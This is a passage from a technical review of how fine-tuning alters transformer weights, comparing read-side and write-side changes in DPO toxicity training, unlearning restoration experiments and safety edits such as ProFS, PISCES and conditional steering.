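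Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, ran a similar test with a DPO model that did learn, preferring the better response in 65 percent of held-out pairs. A control trained on the same pairs with half of the labels swapped scored 51 percent. Altaf compared the updates by stable rank, which is the total squared size of a matrix divided by the squared size of its strongest direction. Stable rank was 0.053 of its maximum for the real preferences, 0.055 for the swapped ones and 0.436 for random noise. Supervised tuning, Wikipedia text and Python code also gave nearly equal values in that model, between 0.093 and 0.097. These results support the general point but do not repeat Ruscio and Thompson's measurement, because stable rank measures how concentrated an update is, not which stream directions it follows. The content of the training did affect the direction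 of the updates. Two DPO runs with real preferences had a cosine of 0.084 with each other, while one of them had a cosine of 0.040 with the swapped run.

The training objective can matter more than these results suggest. Ruscio and Thompson also measured models retrained for text retrieval, where the loss contrasts a matching passage with non-matching ones. In three of the four models, the change to the output matrices was near chance along the prediction directions, but in E5-Mistral, which was trained against non-matches chosen to be difficult, the ratio was 1.71.

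Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *The Path Not Taken* that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers avoided the weights tied to each matrix's own strongest directions, while supervised tuning targeted them. This doesn't contradict the Pythia result, because a weight matrix's strongest directions can differ from the directions in which its inputs vary most.

Zhu and colleagues also compared five reinforcement learning runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. The runs changed overlapping sets of weights in both read and write matrices. The overlap was 0.58 for one layer's query matrix and 0.55 for its attention output matrix, compared with the 0.43 and 0.37 expected if the runs had changed weights independently. The changes formed stripes along particular channels inside the attention heads. The relative subspace fraction doesn't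 measure these channels, because they are on the side of each matrix that doesn't connect to the residual stream.

Reinforcement learning left 36 to 92 percent of the stored weights unchanged. Most of this sparsity disappeared at a higher learning rate, so low-precision storage had probably rounded many small changes away. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (Sasaki, 2026) proposes another cause of sparse updates in DPO: the gradients from the preferred and rejected responses partly cancel.

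### Training only one side

Ruscio and Thompson tested whether the read weights are the best place to train, as one might expect if late training changes them in a distinctive way. They used low-rank adapters (LoRA), which freeze a weight matrix W and train a small addition BA, where A and B are thin matrices. They put adapters on the query and key matrices, the output matrices, the internal reads (value and MLP input matrices), or all of these, always with the same number of trainable parameters.

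Adapters on the query and key matrices alone achieved about 83 percent of the loss reduction from adapters everywhere. Adapters on only the output matrices, or only the internal reads, matched the full set. The query and key matrices, which had the clearest directional pattern, were thus the least effective place to train, though not by a wide margin. The experiment used two seeds and supervised tuning, and it measured loss instead of behaviour.

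Independent studies of adapters also give little support to a special role for queries and keys, although none of them separates reading from writing cleanly:

- *LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, compared adapters on attention matrices with adapters on MLP matrices in Llama-3.1-8B. The attention adapters did clearly worse with about the same number of parameters. Each group contained both read and write matrices.
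- *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* (2026) switched off trained adapters one projection at a time. The value adapters accounted for about 46 percent of the effect within attention, and the query and key adapters for about 27 percent each. Together, then, the two that determine where a head looks slightly outweighed the one that determines what it carries.
- Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Adapter Placement*, estimated how much gradient an adapter would receive at the start of training. In Qwen3-8B, one early MLP output matrix accounted for 15 to 18 percent of the total over 252 matrices. In Llama-3.1-8B, a single adapter on the corresponding matrix raised the average score on six benchmarks to 61.8, compared with 58.2 for adapters throughout the model.

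*Who Reasons in the Large Language Models?* (2025) likewise proposes that a write matrix, the attention output projection, is mainly responsible for the abilities that reasoning training adds.

An adapter on an output matrix has a matrix A that reads the layer's activations, so the adapter can respond to a new combination of them, much as ROME's update does. It can therefore do more than change what existing neurons write where they already fire together. This may be why training the output matrices alone works so well even though the neurons' read weights stay fixed.

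### Matched edits to reading and writing

Ruscio and Thompson also checked whether later layers respond differently to read-side and write-side edits. At a layer two thirds of the way up, they halved the component along one concept direction, either in the query and key matrices or in the two output matrices. The write edit can't affect attention scores in its own layer, because the layer has already computed them. In later layers, the read edit changed attention scores 0.93 to 0.97 times as much as the write edit did, in every model and training stage.

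So a difference in where training changes the weights doesn't imply a difference in how far an edit's effects spread. The match is less exact than it appears from the ratios, because the edits had the same direction and nominal strength but differed in actual size. Two edits can also change attention scores by equal amounts but affect different tokens.

### Write edits after alignment

The last experiment tested whether directions taken from the unembedding still control what aligned models write. Ruscio and Thompson averaged the unembedding vectors of a group of related tokens, such as capital cities, to get a unit vector u. They then used rank-one edits to halve what every attention and MLP output matrix writes along u, and measured the log-probability of the right answer on prompts about capitals, continents and chemical elements.

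| Model | Change in log-probability (nats) |
|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, base | −3.43 |
| Llama-3-8B, supervised | −2.67 |
| Tülu-3-8B, DPO | −1.94 |
| Mistral-7B, supervised | −0.92 |
| Mistral-7B, DPO and ORPO | about 0 |
| OLMo-2-7B, supervised | −2.65 |
| OLMo-2-7B, DPO | −0.03 |

A change of −3.43 divides the probability by about 31. Random directions at the same nominal strength had almost no effect in any model. So the output matrices in most aligned models still write along these directions, which is consistent with separate findings that toxic value vectors stay in place after preference training.

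On Pythia, where Ruscio and Thompson also matched the actual size of the control edits, the edit worked about equally well after text training, supervised tuning and DPO, lowering the log-probability by 3.78 to 4.06 nats. It also raised perplexity on unrelated text by 31 to 65 percent. Nearly all of that increase came from the part of u inside the 50 prediction directions. An edit using only the rest of u still lowered the log-probability by 1.3 to 1.5 nats and left perplexity almost unchanged.

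The results for the DPO versions of OLMo-2 and Mistral are hard to explain. Ruscio and Thompson suggest that the edit fails when alignment has changed the unembedding along many directions, which would give that change a high stable rank, but their own figures fit this poorly. Tülu's DPO stage has the highest stable rank in the sample, 163.6, and the edit still worked there. OLMo-2's change, measured from the base model, has a stable rank of 15.4 both before and after DPO, yet the edit worked before and failed after. Neither the ratios along the prediction directions nor the spread of the unembedding change would have predicted OLMo-2's failure, so a write edit that works on a supervised model needs testing again after preference training.

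## Restoring one side after toxicity training or unlearning

The direction of a weight change doesn't show whether the change altered the model's behaviour. To find out, researchers take versions of a model from before and after training and copy weights, or activations computed on some text, from one into the other. The best-known experiments concern unlearning, which is training meant to make a model forget particular knowledge, and training against toxic output. In both cases neurons fired differently afterwards, but what they write hardly changed. A neuron can fire less even when its read weights stay the same, so these results don't establish that training works on the read side.

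### Changed read weights and changed input

Suppose a neuron has key k and receives the stream x before training, and has key k′ and receives x′ afterwards. Its match with the stream changes by

k′ · x′ − k · x = (k′ − k) · x′ + k · (x′ − x)

The first term comes from the neuron's own read weights. The second comes from its input, and so from whatever earlier components now write.

If a neuron's key is k = (1, 0) and the stream is x = (2, 1), the match k · x is 2. Changing the key to (−0.5, 1) brings the match to zero, and so does shifting the stream to (0, 1) while leaving the key alone. The neuron is silent in both cases, so its activation alone doesn't show which change was made. But the shifted stream also reaches every other component at that depth, so the second change is a write-side change to something earlier rather than a read-side change to this neuron.

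### Toxicity training in GPT-2 medium

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked for the weights behind toxic output in GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers of 4,096 neurons. They trained a toxicity probe on the last layer's stream and picked out the value vectors closest to it in direction. Many of these vectors promoted swear words or insults when projected onto the vocabulary. Subtracting one of them from the stream during generation lowered the model's toxicity score on 1,199 provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.305.

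They then trained the model with DPO on pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations. The toxicity score fell to 0.208, while perplexity rose only from 21.7 to 23.3. The toxic neurons fired less than before, yet the weights hardly changed. Every weight matrix and vector in the model kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original, including the toxic neurons' key vectors (their read weights) and value vectors.

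Lee and colleagues attribute the drop in activation to a change in the input. On the same prompts, the stream reaching layer 19 had moved consistently in one direction, out of the region where one of the most toxic neurons fires. This explanation seems right, but the cosines alone don't prove it. A key can turn by 8 degrees and still have a cosine of 0.99 with the original, and that turn could matter for a neuron that only weakly matches the stream. Applying the original keys to the trained model's stream would show how much of the drop comes from the keys and how much from the stream.

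The shift seems to come from small changes to value vectors in earlier layers. Most of those changes pointed against the shift, but they can still produce it because GPT-2's nonlinearity gives an inactive neuron a small negative activation instead of zero. As with a gated neuron, a change to the value vector then moves the stream the opposite way. The individual effects are tiny, but they add up. If 10,000 neurons have an activation of −0.1 and each value vector moves by 0.001 in the direction −u, the stream moves by 1 along u. The cosines show only that the directions agree, not what share of the shift these value vectors produced.

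On this account, DPO made many small write-side changes in earlier layers, which reduced the activation of later neurons whose own weights barely changed. Lee and colleagues also confirmed that the trained model was still capable of the toxic behaviour.

### Beyond the toxic neurons

The toxic neurons fired less, but that doesn't show how much this reduced toxicity. Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Lee, measured the effect in four models in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024). They took each model before DPO and fixed the activations of the 256 neurons with the most toxic value vectors at their post-DPO averages. They also patched a much larger set of neurons, sorted into four groups. They scored toxicity with a different classifier, so their GPT-2 figures don't match the earlier ones.

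| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | 256 toxic neurons patched | Four groups patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

The toxic neurons account for 24 percent of DPO's effect in GPT-2, 16.5 percent in Mistral, and about 3 percent or less in the other two models. This corrects the claim that DPO works mainly by lowering the activations of a few toxic neurons. It doesn't overturn the finding about weights, since Yang and colleagues also report cosine similarities of 0.99 between value vectors before and after training in all four models.

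To find the rest of the effect, they looked at every MLP neuron. A neuron with activation a and value vector v contributes a (v · w) to toxicity, where w is the probe's direction scaled to length 1. DPO lowered this contribution for 52 to 58 percent of neurons and raised it for the others, so the overall reduction is the modest difference between a large total decrease and a large total increase. The four groups contain the neurons whose contribution fell.

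| Value vector | Activation before DPO | Effect before DPO | What DPO changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the probe | Positive | Adds toxicity | Activation fell, so the neuron adds less |
| Along the probe | Negative | Removes toxicity | Activation became more negative, so it removes more |
| Against the probe | Positive | Removes toxicity | Activation rose, so it removes more |
| Against the probe | Negative | Adds toxicity | Activation rose towards zero, so it adds less |

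The earlier study considered only the kind of neuron in the top row. In Llama, patching all of the roughly 60,000 neurons of that kind lowered the score to 0.488, no further than patching the 256 did. Most of the reduction in Llama came after Yang and colleagues also patched the neurons that already removed toxicity.

The near match between the four groups and DPO is less striking than it looks, because the groups in the table are just the possible combinations of two signs, not four discovered kinds of neuron. The patch includes only neurons that moved in the wanted direction, which probably explains why it beats DPO in two models. In Llama, the patch also did more damage than DPO, lowering a measure of word overlap with real Wikipedia text from 0.225 to 0.207, compared with 0.221 for DPO.

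A second experiment is more convincing because it didn't use the trained model's activations. Yang and colleagues selected 55 percent of the neurons and changed each one's activation by 1 percent, using the signs in the table to decide whether to raise or lower it. Compared with DPO, toxicity was as low or lower in all four models, but word overlap fell further. So small changes to many neurons are enough to produce an effect of this size.

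All of these results depend on a single probe direction. When Yang and colleagues tried three toxic directions in GPT-2, most value vectors pointed along some of them and against others, so they no longer fit the groups. The experiments also can't separate the effect of the read weights from that of the input, because fixing an activation bypasses both.

### The knowledge recovery score

Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024) asked the same kind of question about unlearning in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*. They trained LLaMA2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B to forget ten well-known concepts each, such as Harry Potter, Star Wars and eBay. They used two training methods, DPO and gradient difference, the second of which makes the unwanted text less likely while holding the model's behaviour steady on other text. They then restored one part of the original model at a time, in five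 neighbouring layers, and measured how fully the original answers returned.

Their knowledge recovery score compares logits over the next 30 tokens on ten questions about each concept:

score = 1 − (error after restoring) / (error before restoring)

Each error is the mean squared difference from the original model's logits. If unlearning produced an error of 4 and restoring part of the model reduced it to 1, the score would be 0.75. A score of 1 means restoring that part recovered the original logits, and a score of 0 means it left the error unchanged.

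In a stricter version of the experiment, Hong and colleagues held the other parts at their unlearned values, so that restoring an attention output, for example, couldn't also correct later MLP activations.

| Restored part | Score | Score with the other parts held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Value vectors | Below 0.001 | Very small |
| Attention outputs | Above 0.4 in deep layers | About 0.08 (LLaMA) and 0.2 (OLMo) at most |
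| MLP activations | 0.8 or more in the last two or three layers | 0.8 or more in the last three layers |
| Attention outputs and MLP activations | Above 0.9 at the peak | |

Hong and colleagues conclude that these unlearning methods leave the knowledge in the value vectors intact and change how the model retrieves it, mainly through the activations of the last few MLP layers.

### What a restored activation carries

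This conclusion is questionable because the two kinds of restoration supply different information. A value vector is the same for every question, but the original model computed each activation for a specific question, using all the knowledge stored in its weights. Restoring activations near the end of the model therefore supplies much of the answer, regardless of where the relevant knowledge was stored.

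Some algebra shows how uneven the comparison is. Let W be a layer's original output matrix and a its original activations, and let unlearning change them to W + D and a + e. Restoring one or the other changes the layer's output by

value vectors restored: −D (a + e)

activations restored: −(W + D) e

D includes only the change training made to this one matrix. If training changed every matrix slightly, D is small everywhere, and undoing it in five layers will achieve little. But e, the change in activations, accumulates over all the earlier layers.

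A toy model can reproduce the whole pattern even when training changes only value vectors. Suppose ten layers each write 1 to the same coordinate of the stream, and a final neuron's activation is the amount by which the total exceeds 9.5, or zero if it doesn't. The total is 10, so the activation is 0.5. Training then shrinks the value vectors so that each layer writes 0.9, which lowers the total to 9 and the activation to zero. Restoring the value vectors in any five layers raises the total only to 9.5, so the activation stays at zero. Setting the final neuron's activation back to 0.5 restores the original behavior completely. Someone following the reasoning of Hong and colleagues would wrongly conclude that training left the value vectors unchanged.

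Later experiments confirm that activations can carry an answer into a model that lacks it. In *TULIP*, Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of Llama-3.1-8B on questions about invented authors and a second copy on the same material with some of the authors left out. The second copy predicted 61 percent of the answer tokens about the missing authors, presumably because many of those tokens are easy to guess. When Kim and colleagues replaced its stream vector at the last position with the first copy's, it predicted all of them. The second copy had never seen the facts, so this recovery can't mean that it had stored them. The parallel with unlearning isn't exact, because this experiment replaced the whole stream at one position, while Hong and colleagues replaced MLP activations.

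In *Representational Inertia*, Sharma and Trivedi (2026) ran a control on three genuinely unlearned versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model, using multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. They patched in the original model's activations from a copy of each question with the answer options in a different order. The patched models picked the letter that was correct for the reordered copy 61 to 64 percent of the time, and the letter that was correct for the question in the prompt only 11 to 13 percent of the time, so the answer came from the patched activations.

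The 2024 experiments support a narrower conclusion than the one Hong and colleagues drew. Restoring value vectors in any five neighbouring layers doesn't bring back the original answers, and the final MLP layers of an unlearned model receive or compute something different from before. Neither result shows that the value vectors still contain the knowledge or that the read weights changed, and none of the experiments restored the read weights.

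### Comparing like with like

A fair comparison would restore weights on both sides, using two copies of the trained model. One copy would get back the original key vectors in every layer and keep its trained value vectors. The other would get back the original value vectors and keep its trained keys. Both copies would then run on the same text with all activations recomputed, and neither would receive anything specific to the question. In the toy model, restoring all the value vectors recovers the neuron's full activation and restoring the keys recovers none of it, which is the correct result.

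The reverse experiment would put only the new keys, or only the new value vectors, into the original model to test which suppresses the behaviour. Both experiments are worth doing because the two sides can depend on each other. If the new keys work only with the new value vectors, restoring either original side will undo the training, but neither new side will reproduce its effect alone. Attention heads need the same experiments, with their value matrices as a separate group. None of the toxicity or unlearning studies described here did this. The closest is Sun and colleagues' Weight Patching, which used neurons' read and write weights separately, but only to rank the neurons.

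Activation patching can still show whether a model retains knowledge, provided that the activations come from the model under test. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, patch the unlearned model's stream into the original model, at the positions that predict the answer, and record how far the answer's log-probability falls. They repeat this with a model that never trained on the facts. If U is the fall with the unlearned model's stream and N is the fall with the other model's, their score is

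Σ min(max(U, 0), N) / Σ N

where the sums run over the layers in which N is above 0.05. A score of 1 means that the unlearned model's stream is as useless to the original model as the stream of a model without the facts. A score of 0 means that it works as well as the original stream. At one layer in their example, U was 0.436 and N was 1.713, so the layer counts as 25 percent erased.

The original model still encodes the facts and might retrieve them from earlier positions, which the patch doesn't change. The baseline accounts for this, because the same retrieval can happen when the patched stream comes from the model without the facts. But the score doesn't distinguish erased knowledge from a stream so distorted that the original model can't use it. Lee, Kim and Jo acknowledge that the score treats excessive unlearning as perfect unlearning. The score also measures the stream as a whole,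 so it can't be used to attribute the change to read or write weights.

Vocabulary projection and patching can give quite different estimates of how much knowledge unlearning has erased. In a model that had learned to answer "I don't know" instead of "historical fiction", the estimate was 80 percent with projection and 21 percent with patching. The model seems to have kept the information in a form that later layers could use but the output matrix couldn't decode directly.

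### Removed knowledge or lost access

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) distinguishes three levels of forgetting: suppressed output, weakened internal representations, and real removal, which it calls an open challenge. Work since 2025 suggests that most methods fall short of removal, some by much more than others.

Lee, Kim and Jo applied their score to 150 unlearned versions of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, produced with eight methods. In a separate set of models, a cutoff of 0.77 best separated those trained on the facts from those that weren't. Only two of the eight methods passed this cutoff when each used the settings that were best by other measures. Gradient difference scored 0.52, and training the model to answer "I don't know" scored 0.25. One model trained to answer this way scored 0.62 on yes-or-no questions and below 0.05 on names, titles and descriptions, perhaps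 because "I don't know" partly contradicts a "yes" but has little to do with a book title.

These facts were about invented authors, and the model learned them through fine-tuning. Knowledge of Harry Potter, which a model learns from many passages during pretraining, may be harder to remove.

Sharma and Trivedi tested for retained knowledge without using the original model's activations. They trained probes on each model's own stream to identify the right answer letter. With chance at 25 percent, the probes reached 67 percent in the original model, 53 percent in one unlearned version, and 32 and 33 percent in the other two. Other tests also indicated that the unlearned models retained some knowledge, with the amount depending on the method. Restoring whole blocks of original weights recovered accuracy too. Unlike activations, weights contain nothing about the particular question being asked,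 but the restored blocks might themselves hold the missing facts.

The clearest evidence of retention comes from facts that a model can't infer. In *Beyond Superficial Forgetting*, Guo, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on random birth dates. Gradient ascent, which trains a model to make the unwanted text less likely, cut the model's accuracy from 99.3 to 23.5 percent. Further training that didn't include the tested dates raised accuracy back to 87.2 percent. Because the dates were random, the model couldn't have learned them from that training, so its weights must have retained them.

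Guo and colleagues go further and argue that a few modified "cover layers" hide knowledge that other layers still hold. Their evidence that the model retains the knowledge is much stronger than their evidence for where it sits. They cite the 2024 restoration experiments for the idea and estimate the knowledge's location from the size of the gradients in each layer. The gradients are largest in the last two layers, but they exclude those layers because they think the large gradients are probably a side effect of producing the output. Their method, which retrains selected blocks inside a copy of the original model, limited accuracy on the birth dates to 43.9 percent after the further training.

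A rise in accuracy after further training is weaker evidence of recovered knowledge when the model can answer the questions from general ability. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes a model badly damaged by unlearning, where later training partly repaired the model rather than restoring the targeted knowledge. If the questions ask for random dates, general repair can't supply an answer unless the model still stores the date.

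A model can retain knowledge that is hard to recover. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) found cases in which updating the weights recovered the knowledge, but rewording the questions or storing the weights less precisely did not. So "lost access" can mean anything from needing a different phrasing to needing more training. The review *SoK* (2025) argues that suppression may be enough for many uses, as long as the model doesn't reproduce the knowledge under the conditions in which people will use the model.

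Several results suggest where knowledge might remain after unlearning. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) used sparse autoencoders and found that most unlearning methods left the information recoverable in intermediate layers. According to *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), unlearning mostly changes the main axes along which a model's representations vary and leaves the minor ones alone. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) studied networks that compute logical rules, where one can see how the neurons encode each rule. Later training partly restored erased rules, and the recovery involved neurons with every kind of role in the encoding. None of these results places the remaining knowledge specifically in value vectors.

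*Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) comes closer to comparing edits by side. Methods that train on a loss suppressed only the wordings used in training, and 77 to 87 percent of the resulting models failed a test with new paraphrases because they retained the facts. Methods that alter weights directly made models forget the facts across wordings but damaged knowledge the models were supposed to keep. One masks gate weights, which is a read-side edit. Another subtracts a task vector, which is the whole difference between two sets of weights and can change both sides, so the broader forgetting can't be attributed to the read side alone.

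## Choosing the side for a safety edit

It helps to judge a safety edit by whether it stops the harmful behaviour, which inputs it acts on, what else it damages, and whether it survives further training. The choice between the read side and the write side most directly affects which inputs the edit acts on and what else it damages.

### A neuron that gives medical advice

Suppose a ReLU neuron detects medical topics and pushes the model toward overconfident advice. The first input coordinate measures how medical the text is, and the second measures how far the writer is asking about their own situation. The first output coordinate makes the wording more certain, and the second makes medical vocabulary more likely. The neuron's key is (1, 0) on the input coordinates, and its value is (2, 1) on the output coordinates.

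Text A is a question about whether to stop taking a medicine, text B about how aspirin works, and text C about whether to sign a lease. A confident tone suits B but not A, so the aim is to remove that tone on A and change nothing else.

| Text | Original output | Key changed to (1, −1) | Value changed to (0, 1) | New neuron added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = (2, 2) | (4, 2) | (0, 0) | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
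| B = (2, 0) | (4, 2) | (4, 2) | (0, 2) | (4, 2) |
| C = (0, 2) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

The key edit acts on the right text but also removes the medical vocabulary there. The value edit keeps the vocabulary but also removes the certainty from the aspirin answer. The edit in the last column leaves the original neuron unchanged and adds a second one with key (1, 1), bias −2 and value (−2, 0). The new neuron fires only when a text is both medical and personal, and cancels the certainty when it does.

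The key edit and the new neuron work only if the residual stream separates personal questions from general ones at this layer, because otherwise no key can distinguish A from B. The table also omits what other components contribute. If they add 10 units of certainty on A, each of the three edits lowers the total only from 14 to 10.

### Removing a toxic subspace from output weights

Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO*, applied a write-side edit to whole layers. Their method, ProFS, has four steps:

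1. Run the model on pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences, and subtract one sentence's vector from the other's at each layer.
2. Remove from these differences the direction of the average non-toxic sentence, which mostly promotes common words such as "the" and "and".
3. Find the k perpendicular directions v₁, …, v_k that account for most of what remains, using singular value decomposition.
4. Replace each MLP output matrix W in the upper layers with (I − P) W, where P = Σ v_i v_iᵀ.

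The edit used two directions in GPT-2 medium and ten in the larger models. At layer 14 of GPT-2, the top two directions promoted swear words and insults, while the next two promoted ordinary topics such as politics.

With 500 sentence pairs, ProFS lowered GPT-2 medium's toxicity score on provocative prompts from 48.0 to 26.8 percent. DPO lowered it to 36.4 percent with 2,000 pairs. But ProFS hurt ordinary text prediction more, raising perplexity from 29.7 to 32.5, while DPO raised it to 29.9. In four models with 6 to 7 billion parameters, average accuracy on seven benchmarks changed by less than one percentage point.

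The damage depends on what else uses the removed directions. When Uppaal and colleagues skipped the second step, toxicity fell to 9.9 percent, which would have seemed the better result judged on toxicity alone, but perplexity rose to 94.9 and the model produced nonsense.

ProFS hardly depends on which text in each pair is labeled toxic. When the labels were swapped in half of the pairs, toxicity was 28.2 percent after ProFS and 51.4 percent after DPO. The DPO figure is higher than the unedited model's. Swapping a pair's labels only reverses the sign of its difference vector, and a projection removes a direction regardless of its sign. For the same reason, ProFS removes the contributions of neurons that write against toxicity along with those of neurons that write toxicity. DPO, by contrast, strengthened many of the neurons that write against toxicity in the models that Yang and colleagues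 studied.

Uppaal and colleagues describe ProFS as a denoised version of a single DPO step, but their derivation fits a read-side edit better. In their simplified model, the toxic directions enter the gradient of W through W's inputs, which would justify W (I − P) instead of (I − P) W. Their measurements, however, support a connection on the output side. The toxic subspace captured substantially more of the first DPO gradient for the MLP output matrices than of a random matrix, especially in later layers.

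The main experiments didn't test whether the edit survives further training. Uppaal and colleagues edited a version of Mistral-7B using broader preference data. In some example conversations, this model declined malicious requests that contained no toxic words and still answered harmless requests that contained them.

### Erasing a concept from value vectors

A more selective write-side edit changes only the value vectors that carry a concept. Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, do this with a method called PISCES. They take a sparse autoencoder trained on a layer's MLP outputs and use vocabulary projection to find features for the concept, such as Harry Potter, then check the features by hand. Next they apply the encoder to each of the layer's value vectors. If m is a vector's score on a chosen feature and M is the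 highest score of any value vector, the edit is

m → −μM whenever m ≥ τM

where τ sets how many vectors change and μ sets how strongly. The decoder then turns the edited scores back into a value vector.

Because the new score is negative, the edited neurons push against the concept instead of just no longer promoting it. Hakimi and colleagues aim for a similar reversal with Output Vector Editing, but for a single token. However, both test models have gated neurons, whose activations can be negative, and when they are, the edited vector adds the concept to the stream. The autoencoder was also trained on sums of many value vectors, so it may not decompose a single one correctly.

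The tests covered eleven concepts in Gemma-2-2B-it and Llama-3.1-8B-it. MEMIT and AlphaEdit edit weights directly, ELM trains a low-rank adapter, and RMU fine-tunes the model to change its internal representations. Each cell gives performance as a percentage of the original model's, first for Gemma and then for Llama.

| Method | Questions on the concept | Similar topics | General knowledge | The concept after further training |
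|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 16.1 / 24.5 | 38.0 / 58.7 | 56.9 / 92.8 | 52.1 / 100.8 |
| AlphaEdit | 24.5 / 73.6 | 40.1 / 77.2 | 57.0 / 80.7 | 79.5 / 102.3 |
| ELM | 15.0 / 21.2 | 53.9 / 71.1 | 89.3 / 98.2 | 85.4 / 103.1 |
| RMU | 21.8 / 8.3 | 77.2 / 86.7 | 92.3 / 99.3 | 79.4 / 93.2 |
| PISCES | 14.3 / 7.7 | 84.1 / 87.6 | 97.2 / 99.4 | 51.5 / 65.4 |

PISCES stopped the behaviour no better than its closest rival in either model. The differences were less than one point, well within the margin of error. Its advantage in Gemma was that it affected similar topics less. In Llama, RMU matched PISCES on the first three measures, and the two differed only after further training. MEMIT's good result after further training in Gemma is weak evidence in its favour, because the edited model had lost over 40 percent of its general knowledge score.

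Even with PISCES, further training restored much of the suppressed knowledge, with Gemma regaining 43 percent of the lost accuracy and Llama 63 percent. The edit survived better than the others, but still not well. The results also provide little evidence about which side to edit, because MEMIT is a write-side method too and did far worse on most measures.

Across the eleven concepts in Gemma, accuracy on a concept after erasure tended to be lower when the features matched it more closely (a correlation of −0.72). Erasure worked best for concepts like golf and baseball and less well for uranium, which lacked precise features. Editing more features correlated with lower general knowledge (−0.64), which Gur-Arieh and colleagues attribute to accumulated errors in reconstructing the vectors.

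### Looking a fact up and expressing it

The depth of an edit can matter more than its side. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) studied how Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B answer questions about which sport an athlete plays. Early MLPs look up the sport and add it to the residual stream at the athlete's name. Later heads and MLPs express it as an answer. To find the lookup stage, the researchers trained a probe for the sport at each layer and picked the MLPs where its accuracy rose steeply, between layers 2 and 7 or 8.

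They then fine-tuned only those MLPs and compared the results with fine-tuning other components. Causal tracing and attribution patching (a fast approximation of activation patching) select components by their effect on the output, which tends to favour later components. In one experiment, the models had to forget that basketball players play basketball. The first two columns show how often the model still answered "basketball".

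| Components trained | Usual prompt | Multiple choice | Accuracy on other athletes | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup MLPs | 0.2% | 11.0% | 99.5% | 61.3% |
| Chosen by causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 99.8% | 61.1% |
| Chosen by attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% | 100.0% | 60.2% |
| All MLPs | 0.0% | 27.9% | 99.4% | 60.6% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% | 98.5% | 59.5% |

Attribution patching looks perfect on the usual prompt, but the model still chose basketball three quarters of the time on multiple-choice questions. The advantage of the lookup MLPs over the whole model is less clear. A model that had forgotten the answer would pick basketball from four sports about 25 percent of the time, so a rate of 11 percent suggests avoidance more than deeper forgetting.

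A second experiment changed the sport that the model associated with 16 or 64 athletes. The lookup MLPs had a clearer advantage here. Edits to them carried over to multiple-choice questions more than 40 percentage points better than edits to components chosen by causal tracing or to the whole model. Further training recovered about 20 percent of the original answers after the lookup edits, and up to 63 percent after edits chosen by causal tracing. But recovery was close to that of the lookup edits when the whole model, all MLPs or randomly chosen components were edited. On CounterFact, no more than 7 percent of the original answers returned, whichever components were edited. The relearning results are therefore a good reason not to edit the components chosen by causal tracing, but weaker evidence for editing the lookup stage in particular.

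Guo and colleagues explain the difference by saying that edits based on effects on the output change how the fact is expressed but leave the fact itself in the residual stream. Their probes support this, since the old sport remained almost perfectly readable in early layers after such edits. Their analysis of the weights is less convincing, because the weights they selected were hardly concentrated in the expression components. When they learned which weights to switch off for CounterFact edits, causal tracing led them to select 0.15 percent of the weights in the expression MLPs, 0.11 percent in the expression heads and 0.13 percent in the lookup MLPs.

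Every component at the lookup and expression stages has both a read side and a write side, so the choice of stage is separate from the choice of side. Guo and colleagues trained the input, gate and output weights of the lookup MLPs together. Their edit could have stopped an early neuron from recognising an athlete's name (a read-side change) or made it write "golf" instead of "basketball" (a write-side change). Either change would remove the old sport from what all later components read. At the expression stage, an edit could change a head's queries and keys to stop it attending to the athlete, or change its output matrix to make it deliver something else. Either edit would leave the sport in the residual stream for other heads to use. The number of later components that read the result probably explains why lookup edits carry over to new question formats, and that number depends on where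 the neuron sits rather than which of its sides changed.

The study by Guo, Wen and colleagues, mentioned earlier for its birth-date test, also compares methods that work at different depths. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, their method of retraining selected blocks held accuracy on the years of historical events to 36.0 percent after further training, compared with 50.6 to 68.3 percent for five other methods. But on Zephyr-7B, it did no better than gradient difference on birth dates (47.1 against 46.5 percent). Their method also trains whole layers, so its results don't separate the effects of the read and write sides either.

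### Detecting first, then steering

Conditional steering combines the two sides. A detector w decides whether to act, and a separate vector s determines the change:

x → x + αs if w · x > t, and x → x otherwise

This resembles the added neuron in the medical example but switches fully on at the threshold t. Because w and s are separate, w can be a direction that detects well, such as a regularised discriminant, while s is one that steers well, such as a mean difference.

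Sadeghi and Becker tried this to make models say "I don't know" instead of giving wrong answers. For each of 4,000 factual questions, they recorded the model's most likely answer and five random samples. They counted an error as uncertain if none of the six answers was correct and the main answer appeared in at most two samples, and as confident if it appeared in at least four. They first steered the model towards "unknown" on every question, then only on questions that a probe flagged before the model began to answer. They set the probe's threshold so that it flagged a tenth of the questions the model had answered correctly.

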